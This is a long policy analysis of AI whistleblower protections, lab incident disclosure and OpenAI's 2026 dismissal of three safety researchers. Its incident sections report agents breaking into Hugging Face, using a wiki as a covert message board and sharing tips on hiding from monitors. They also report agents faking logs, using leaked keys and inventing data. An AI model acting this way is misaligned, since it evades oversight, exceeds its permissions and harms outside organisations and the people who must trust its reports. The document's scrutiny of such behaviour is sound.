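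Obernolte and Trahan released the draft for comment before introducing it formally, and it does not appear to have been introduced under its original name. Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that by August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the representatives who had helped release the draft, wanted a committee to take up a bill called the FRONTIER Act in September, with added language on containing AI.

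### "Substantial and specific danger" against catastrophic risk

Like the federal proposals, California's SB 53 refers to a "specific and substantial danger", but it also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

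SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers how a lab stores its models, so bad security can count as one. An employee could argue that terrorists might steal the weights and use the model to make a biological weapon. But if a foreign intelligence service stole the model and its officers directed it in an attack on power stations, that would not count as a cyberattack without human oversight, however many people died. A foreign state's use of a stolen model in its own cyber operations is one of the most likely results of theft, and SB 53's catastrophe clause mostly doesn't cover it.

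Grassley's standard has no minimum number of deaths, and it includes dangers to national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying the similar standard for federal employees have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. LawAI likewise compares SB 53 with New York law, under which a serious danger to one person can be enough. It observes that an expected 49 deaths would apparently be too few under SB 53.

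One advantage of California's threshold is that a lab can tell roughly what it covers. "Substantial and specific" is vaguer, and an employee and a manager could disagree in good faith about whether a danger qualifies. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears about highly speculative future harms would not qualify. But a precise number of deaths does little to help an employee decide whether to speak up, because nobody can reliably estimate how many people a stolen model might kill.

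### One weakness, three possible recipients

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian lab finds that several hundred colleagues can copy an unreleased model's weights without leaving a record, but nobody has stolen anything. The engineer could write to a board member, report to a regulator, or describe the problem privately to an outside safety group. The table assumes that New York's law and the EU's rules would apply to this engineer.

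| Law or bill | Board member | Regulator | Outside safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably protected, but only if the engineer reasonably suspects a violation of law | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Uncertain, and only for a covered employee who reasonably suspects a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Protected on the same conditions | Not protected |
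| New York, section 740 | Probably protected if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition, usually after telling the employer | Not protected |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Protected if the report goes through the internal channel | Protected | Not protected as a private report |
| Grassley's bill and the defence-bill amendment | Probably protected | Protected | Not protected |

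SB 53 may not protect the engineer's letter to the board. It protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee" and to covered employees who can investigate. An outside director is not an employee and does not manage the engineer, so a lab could argue that neither description fits. The anonymous internal channel would be safer, and its reports reach the directors every quarter. Grassley's bill would protect reports to anyone "working for the employer" whom the engineer reasonably believes can act, which fits a director better.

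Protection for internal reports matters a good deal in practice. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company.

SB 53 would protect an employee's report to California's attorney general if it met the law's conditions, but the report might achieve little. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but LawAI also finds that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives labs' own incident reports, but SB 53 does not list it as a recipient for employees' warnings about catastrophic risks. An engineer who knows this might reasonably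 wonder whether a warning would reach anyone able to fix the problem.

Members of Congress have more influence, but SB 53 does not clearly protect reports to them. It protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Grassley's bill names them, so it would protect an employee who gave senators the kind of warning that William Saunders gave in 2024, after he had left OpenAI.

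The engineer would not receive a reward under any of these laws or bills. The SEC can pay rewards in securities cases, but Debevoise reports that the agency's awards fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal year 2025.

### The case that SB 53 protects too little

Critics began attacking SB 53's whistleblower section within months of its signing. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. But another change, made after July 2025, broadened the law by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50.

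Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and says the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and set of remedies. The criticism of the remedies is too strong, because SB 53 offers court orders, legal fees and a favourable burden of proof, and preserves every remedy available under other state laws. The article also describes covered employees as people who warn the public, but SB 53 does not protect public warnings.

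LawAI objects that the single-incident requirement could exclude a model that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months. The House draft has the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion but omits this requirement. LawAI also objects that outside evaluators, who may be the first to notice a danger, have no protection from retaliation if they report it or help a government investigation.

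Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could make them adequate by interpreting them generously. That seems right for the definition of covered employees, which a court could read broadly enough to include security staff, but the 50-person threshold leaves no room for interpretation. Protection for warnings about model weights will therefore depend heavily on how specific the labs' published frameworks are. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

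### Should the law protect reports to private groups?

None of the American laws and bills protects a confidential report to an outside safety group, for good reasons. A public agency can have legal duties to protect what it receives. SB 53, for example, exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. A private group may have no such duties, and its computers may be easier to hack than the lab's. Anyone, including a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, can also call an organisation a safety group. If the law protected every disclosure to such groups, a spy who was caught could claim to be a whistleblower.

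These arguments are strongest when a report describes an unfixed flaw in detail, and weaker when it gives only a general warning. An outsider who reads that "hundreds of people can copy the weights" learns that the lab has a problem but not how to exploit it, though even this could encourage a foreign intelligence service to recruit an employee.

An outside group may, however, understand the problem better than the officials to whom the law steers reports. LawAI writes that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialised expertise to assess AI risks. Congress or California could reduce the risk of leaks by approving a few technically competent organisations, requiring them to keep reports secret, and protecting outside disclosures only when made to them. This would partly meet the Right to Warn signatories' request for an independent recipient.

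The EU directive also protects people who raise concerns publicly if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. Public disclosure is a reasonable last resort for a flaw in a product that customers can stop using, but it is less suitable for poorly secured model weights.

### What the labs promise their own staff

OpenAI (2026) has published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy. It confirms that employees may report to government agencies and names four, including the SEC and California's attorney general. Staff have also had an anonymous 24-hour Integrity Line since April 2024, the month OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

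The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. The policy says some issues "may also be shared" with the board's audit committee, so it does not guarantee that a warning will reach a director. SB 53 does require the company to share covered employees' reports with its directors. A report about weak security might go to the team responsible for the weakness, which is best able to fix it but has the most reason to play it down.

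The policy bans staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of OpenAI's technology to US national security. An employee therefore has to know what the law protects before deciding what to say. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed even about whether a planning document was confidential.

Anthropic made more specific promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable, including security for model weights. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and complaints about that executive can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to forbid them from revealing that such a clause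 exists. This last promise addressed the secrecy that former employees had complained about that summer.

Staff at Google DeepMind come under Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline for reporting concerns but has no special procedure for dangers from frontier models. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared the whistleblowing systems of leading AI companies in summer 2025 and called on all of them to publish their policies. Publication lets staff and outsiders hold a company to its wording, but the policies are still promises by the employer, which also investigates the complaint and decides the reporter's pay and promotion.

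### Tighter access to information in 2025

While labs were promising staff more ways to raise concerns, they were also reducing many employees' access to information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited how many people could learn about sensitive projects. Staff working on one model had to check that a colleague belonged to the same project before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers and required fingerprint checks to enter certain rooms. It had begun tightening its rules the year before and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

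In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for the weights of its most capable models. Among other measures, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how much data could leave the systems that held them. Both make it harder for one dishonest employee to steal a model.

These changes address the kind of complaint that Aschenbrenner and Saunders had made about OpenAI. A lab that took such complaints seriously would have to restrict access, so the new limits are weak evidence of an attempt to silence anyone.

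Tighter security may still make warnings rarer. When only a small group may discuss a project, fewer employees can notice a weakness in it, and those who do have fewer colleagues to check their suspicions with. Anonymous reporting also gives less protection when only a dozen people could have known the facts. Labs can tighten control over model weights without doing all of this damage, because employees can know who is able to copy a model without being able to copy it themselves. For instance, labs could give a few security staff outside each project the right to inspect its access records and report directly to the board.

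## Incidents OpenAI knew of before the public did, summer 2026

Outsiders would need whistleblowers less if labs promptly reported their own security failures. In summer 2026, OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning that its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but its staff had let tests continue after several earlier warning signs. The company also kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German wiki until outside researchers found traces of the takeover.

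The dates below come mainly from four accounts. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the researchers' timeline of the wiki. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report on the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and a letter to OpenAI from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) describe the earlier warning signs.

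| What happened | When | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June, and again on 1–2 July | Probably by 21 or 22 June; OpenAI has given no date | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters |
| Agents reached the internet without permission and used an unapproved message board inside OpenAI | From May | Late May, when an internal team saw both | Early August in part, 26 August in more detail |
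| Security systems flagged suspicious activity | 27 June and 5 July | On-call staff assessed the first alert at the time | 26 August |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Agents affected other organisations less seriously | No full list of dates | During the investigation that followed | In stages from 28 July; OpenAI was still notifying those affected on 5 September |
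| Six further incidents | From October 2025 | Within the six months before it published them, by its own account | 16 September |

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder, which it suspected was an AI agent, had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal monitoring tool raised an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it had this evidence, but it was slow to detect the attack, which had peaked between 11 and 13 July.

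In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an unapproved message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Casar, OpenAI's systems raised another alert on 5 July, and the evaluations again continued.

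The decision of 27 June looks worse now than it may have looked then. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate, so messages between them are not alarming in themselves. But this alert was about movement through the network, and another team had watched agents get onto the internet a month before. Either the on-call staff knew about that and judged badly, or an internal warning had failed to reach the people who could act on it, a kind of reporting problem that RAND counts as part of security. OpenAI's report of 26 August conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

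The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. On 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

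OpenAI's investigation found more affected parties over time. In a statement on 5 September, the company wrote that it was "continuing to notify parties whom our models impacted in less significant ways", but did not name them or say how many there were. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement in full. Notifying organisations privately is often the right first step, since they can check their systems before anyone else learns of a weakness, but it leaves the public unable to judge how far the problem spread.

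### How outsiders found the wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left one another answers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also traded tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. A volunteer moderator noticed the pages on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week, and when they noticed the deletions they made backup copies. Reported totals range from more than 15,000 edits to more than 18,000 posts.

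Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale Collective found all this. After the Hugging Face break-in, they searched the public internet for traces of other AI agents, using Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to suggest where to look. They published their report on 4 September. They found the wiki without an OpenAI insider pointing them to it, although insiders did talk to Reuters about what the company knew.

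About half the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. That was weak evidence, since anyone can choose such a name, but OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. The researchers noticed that visitors from OpenAI's network looked at the wiki on 21 June and that the editing stopped on 22 June. They concluded that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

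If this reasonable inference is right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki almost eleven weeks before the public did, and about four weeks before the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face. The leadership may not have known in June, because an engineer can stop a training run without telling an executive why. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it secret. The burst of new edits on 1 and 2 July suggests that whoever intervened in June had not fixed the underlying problem.

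The activity also extended beyond the wiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, began finding other sites within hours of the report, and volunteers soon traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period his group had studied. OpenAI had written on 5 September that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but it did not name the sites.

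### Why OpenAI said nothing

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment, or unintended behaviour by its models, as a research question. It reported such behaviour in research publications and followed the usual procedure for security incidents only when the behaviour harmed someone's security, as at Hugging Face. Before that attack, it had described agents using the internet in unintended ways, and it saw the wiki as another case "similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

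This is partly fair. The wiki was nearly abandoned, anyone could edit it, and the worst harm seems to have been a tedious clean-up. If a lab announced every odd thing its models did in training, the important cases would be easy to miss.

However, a general description of a behaviour in a research publication doesn't help a moderator who is deleting thousands of pages without knowing where they come from. The similarity also stopped being a good reason for silence after 21 July, because legislators and researchers then wanted to know whether the Hugging Face attack was a one-off. A second group of agents that had shared tips on evading their monitors was directly relevant to that question.

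Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. That counts against an elaborate cover-up. But the evidence had been there all summer without anyone outside OpenAI connecting it to the company, so it would not have been absurd for OpenAI to simply hope nobody would look.

### The allegation about OpenAI's lawyers

Willison quotes a more serious allegation from Reuters. Some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but four people familiar with the matter said others at the company resisted, "including legal advisers". An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

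Willison rightly calls the denial specific and quite narrow. It covers the lawyers but none of the other people who allegedly resisted. It also covers only investigation of "the incident", while Reuters' sources described efforts to widen the inquiry beyond it. The denial and the sources' account could both be true if the lawyers did not object to examining the wiki but opposed a search for similar cases. Nolan describes the Reuters report somewhat differently, as including comments from employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and notes that OpenAI denied that any lawyers had done so.

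OpenAI admits that it knew about the wiki and did not tell the public, but it has not confirmed the date. The claim about the lawyers is disputed, and the claim about executives is an allegation from unnamed people. Lawyers can also have ordinary reasons to keep an inquiry narrow, especially when state attorneys general have told the company to preserve evidence. But if somebody did discourage a wider search, that would matter more than the silence about one wiki, because a lab cannot report incidents it has decided not to look for.

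Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter on 9 September that quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying related incidents had been happening for a while. The statement is consistent with a broader pattern, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, resisted an investigation.

### What Congress had asked

Casar and Patrick Ryan, a Democrat from New York, had asked OpenAI about similar incidents before the wiki became public. They and 27 other members of the House signed a letter to Sam Altman on 10 August, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published. Three of its 23 questions came close to the wiki:

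- How often had the models involved, or related ones, reached the open internet from a training or evaluation environment without authorisation?
- How often in the past year had an internally deployed model or agent acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events had OpenAI disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public?
- Had OpenAI's agents taken actions that affected other companies in similar ways?

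The wiki agents had permission to read the web, so OpenAI could argue that the wording of the first question did not cover them. It could also argue that a dormant wiki is not a company. The second question is harder to avoid because the agents were only supposed to read, but they wrote thousands of pages.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline and four days before the researchers published. According to Casar, a footnote in the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The wiki activity took place in those months, but agents in the Hugging Face evaluations also misbehaved then, so the footnote may refer to either or both. Casar listed the first two questions among those OpenAI had not answered. After the wiki story broke, Ryan wrote on X that OpenAI had refused to answer their questions about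 similar cases.

"Refused" is close to accurate on this point, though a little strong for a partial reply. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI's officials already knew about the wiki when the company sent that reply. Congress had no way to check, and because the letter was not a subpoena, OpenAI did not have to answer it in full.

Anthropic received a similar letter, and Congressman Casar complains in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that, like OpenAI, it failed to address how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits.

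### What the EU and California require labs to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets the deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025. In California, SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

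| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Does the wiki fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Doubtful, since anyone could edit the wiki |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days | No |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Doubtful; the known harm was a clean-up |
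| SB 53 | Access to, alteration of or theft of model weights without authorisation, if it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days | No |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | 15 days | No |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | 15 days | No |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | Arguable |

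If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the EU code would require the lab to report the theft within five days. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so the duty to report would begin only after the harm was done. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also counts lost property, but that definition does not extend the duty to report.

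The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects to OpenAI's complaint that no standard existed, since the company had signed a code that set one. It also accepts that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, which seems right. Benton, in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, describes misalignment as something companies must report under the AI Act, but the code's deadlines depend on what an incident caused, so they don't cover a misaligned model that causes no serious harm.

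The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI knew of it in late June, even the longest reporting deadline ran out in early July. If OpenAI sent the report only after Reuters called, the EU's rules had worked no better than voluntary disclosure. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had answered the Commission while stonewalling Congress, which is possible only if the report came early.

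The Hugging Face break-in fits the EU code much better, as a serious cybersecurity breach. But according to The Next Web (2026), it is unsettled whether the AI Act applies, because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was internal and never on the market. If the Act does not cover such models, it leaves out the period when a lab's newest system is least familiar and, in this case, ran without the safeguards of a released product.

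Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about the wiki. The agents did share ways to hide from monitors, which comes near SB 53's last category, but OpenAI could plausibly deny that agents cheating together on a research task raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face case comes closer to that category. Casar writes that agents there faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and the same agents were able to break into other companies. A regulator could argue that this was deception that raised catastrophic risk.

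While California was negotiating SB 53, OpenAI urged the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU code, according to Fortune (2025). Nathan Calvin, who worked on the law for a small non-profit, argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements. The EU's rule on stolen weights is stricter than California's, but companies would have reported to Brussels rather than California.

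The public would not have learned about the wiki through either system, because under both, reports go to officials and the company makes the first decision about whether an incident qualifies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, response teams investigate, and the company then analyses whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". So when OpenAI found the wiki, it already had a procedure for considering voluntary disclosure, but no rule about when it should disclose.

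### The disclosure framework of 16 September

OpenAI published the rules it had promised on 16 September, the day after Casar's deadline for fuller answers. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
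- If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is twelve business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, which will generally mean a complex case involving third parties, the process will take longer.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it can delay details for legal or security reasons. It says it will lean towards transparency when it is unsure how significant a case is. Employees can go to senior leadership if they think the company should disclose an incident and their colleagues overrule them.

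This improves on having no rule. The two fixed deadlines are close to the longer ones in the EU code, but they lead to publication, and they apply to behaviour that has harmed nobody. An employee can also now point to a written promise if the company delays acting on a case.

But Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the framework is voluntary, and its firm deadlines might not have applied to the wiki. The agents had written to other people's websites, so OpenAI could have put the case on the slowest track. An employee who objected could have appealed to the leadership, but Reuters' sources say OpenAI's officials kept the wiki quiet. The procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, gives an overruled employee no way to go to the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

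*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six incidents OpenAI published with the framework involved unreleased models or training runs. Some models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. One looked for other people's leaked access keys, used one of them, and made up earnings figures when it still could not find the real ones. Others put files on public hosting services or passed answers between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Without the framework, outsiders had no obvious way to discover most of this.

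The incidents also show that disclosure can still come late. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that OpenAI observed the behaviour in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident. A deadline that starts only after staff have found and sorted a case does not shorten that delay. Chen partly blamed the incidents on security controls that were too weak to catch them.

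For lab security more broadly, the framework's greatest limit is that it covers only misalignment. It does not cover a hacker reading an internal forum, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, or an employee stealing model weights. OpenAI has promised to publish within days if a model in training hides a mistake, but the framework contains no such promise for the theft of a model.

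## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff two weeks after it published its rules for disclosing misalignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The three say they did their jobs as the company wanted at the time, and that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

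OpenAI admits it dismissed the three researchers, but the reasons are disputed. Neither side says the company dismissed anyone for reporting a weakness in its security. The researchers' main concerns were about safety, but two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says all three broke the rules that protect its secrets.

The timing was awkward for OpenAI. On 12 September, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord's four commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. That same week, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*,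 OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents.

### Who the three researchers are

All three had worked on the monitorability of a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before it answers. If that text reflects what the model is doing, people can read it and catch misbehaviour early. Before they joined OpenAI, the three started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote it.

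Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. Korbak wrote his doctorate on training language models to follow human intentions and worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. At OpenAI he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and investigated why its Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical point of contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident.

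Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and also took part in the Hugging Face inquiry. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

Wang did not work on the inquiry, as far as the published accounts show. She had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped run its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

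### What each says OpenAI told them

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
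| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | The contact was part of his work, senior people knew about it, and he never shared the company's intellectual property |

The reasons in the table come from the researchers, who heard them in conversation. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and would not tell him what he had said or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his account, in which the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

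Korbak's answer is partly convincing, since a company that appoints someone to talk to an investigator can hardly object when he does. But a point of contact is normally authorised to pass on only what the company has agreed to share, and OpenAI may believe he went further. The letter doesn't entirely rule this out. It describes the inquiry as unprecedented and the internal policies as "being developed in real time", so an honest employee could have broken a rule that was a few days old. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Dated copies of them would help greatly to settle who is right.

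METR could also say whether Korbak told it anything unusual, but it declined to comment on the dismissals, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Its silence is weak evidence for either side, since METR needs OpenAI's consent to examine its systems and has little to gain by getting involved.

Wang's account is the easiest to check. OpenAI's IT department should have a record of her request to have the access removed, and the mail system should have logged when she opened the message and when she told the executive. She says the two inboxes appeared as one, so she could not see who an email was meant for. If she is right, the security weakness was OpenAI's failure to remove access she no longer needed, and she had reported it. Dismissing someone who owns up to an accident within minutes would also be bad for security, because the next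 person might say nothing.

There may be more to the dismissals than is publicly known. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, but its wording doesn't make clear whether each of them did. The case against Wang would be much stronger if she opened several of the executive's emails over a few weeks, but OpenAI has not publicly said that she did.

Balesni's account contains two accusations. He says that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups, and that this implied he had leaked intellectual property. Leaking would be a good reason to dismiss him, but frequent contact with such groups would be a poor one, since his project depended on it. In the letter, he says he checked with his managers, coordinated with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.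 So he did share documents, and the dispute is about what remained in them. Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI had disagreed about much the same thing in 2024.

### The leak inquiry and the Signal chats

The inquiry reportedly began over a matter unrelated to METR. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The technique was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of its design secrets and searched for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

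In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and found that some of them had messaged him with disappearing messages turned on. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research.

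OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood spend six days examining internal records of the Hugging Face attack. It had therefore authorised some contact with Redwood, but the public accounts do not establish whether the Signal chats were related to that work.

Disappearing messages look bad in a leak inquiry because they destroy the evidence of what someone shared. Many careful people also use them for security, since a thief who gets into a phone cannot read deleted messages. But a company's secrets should not be on a private phone at all. Automatic deletion would not excuse sending OpenAI's design details, and it would be irrelevant if the chats contained only gossip and arguments about AI policy.

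The researchers deny in their letter that they were the source for The Information's article and say they do not know who was. They add that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for hard-to-monitor models. That argument is fairly persuasive, though people sometimes leak against their own interests. OpenAI's published statements accuse the researchers of mishandling information but do not say that they talked to The Information.

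An inquiry into one suspicion often turns up something else, which isn't sinister in itself. But it matters whom OpenAI chose to search. The Journal describes the three as having campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny, so they were natural suspects for a leak about a model that was harder to scrutinise. If the security team checked only the phones of people who disliked the new design, it would find violations only among them, even if other staff were just as careless. The result would be much more damning if the team checked everyone who knew about the design. Nobody has said publicly how many phones it asked to see.

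Bloomberg reported, as Nolan recounts, that at least some of the information at the centre of the inquiry was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This makes OpenAI's concerns more credible, because a description of how a lab's computers fit together could help an intruder find the model weights or help a rival copy the set-up. But an investigator of the Hugging Face attack would also have needed to understand this sort of information, since the agents had moved through OpenAI's own network. Bloomberg's report is therefore consistent with either a reckless disclosure or an ordinary conversation with METR.

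### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has explained the dismissals several times, always in general terms. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after the letter appeared, it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the same statement, which Chan (2026) also quotes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

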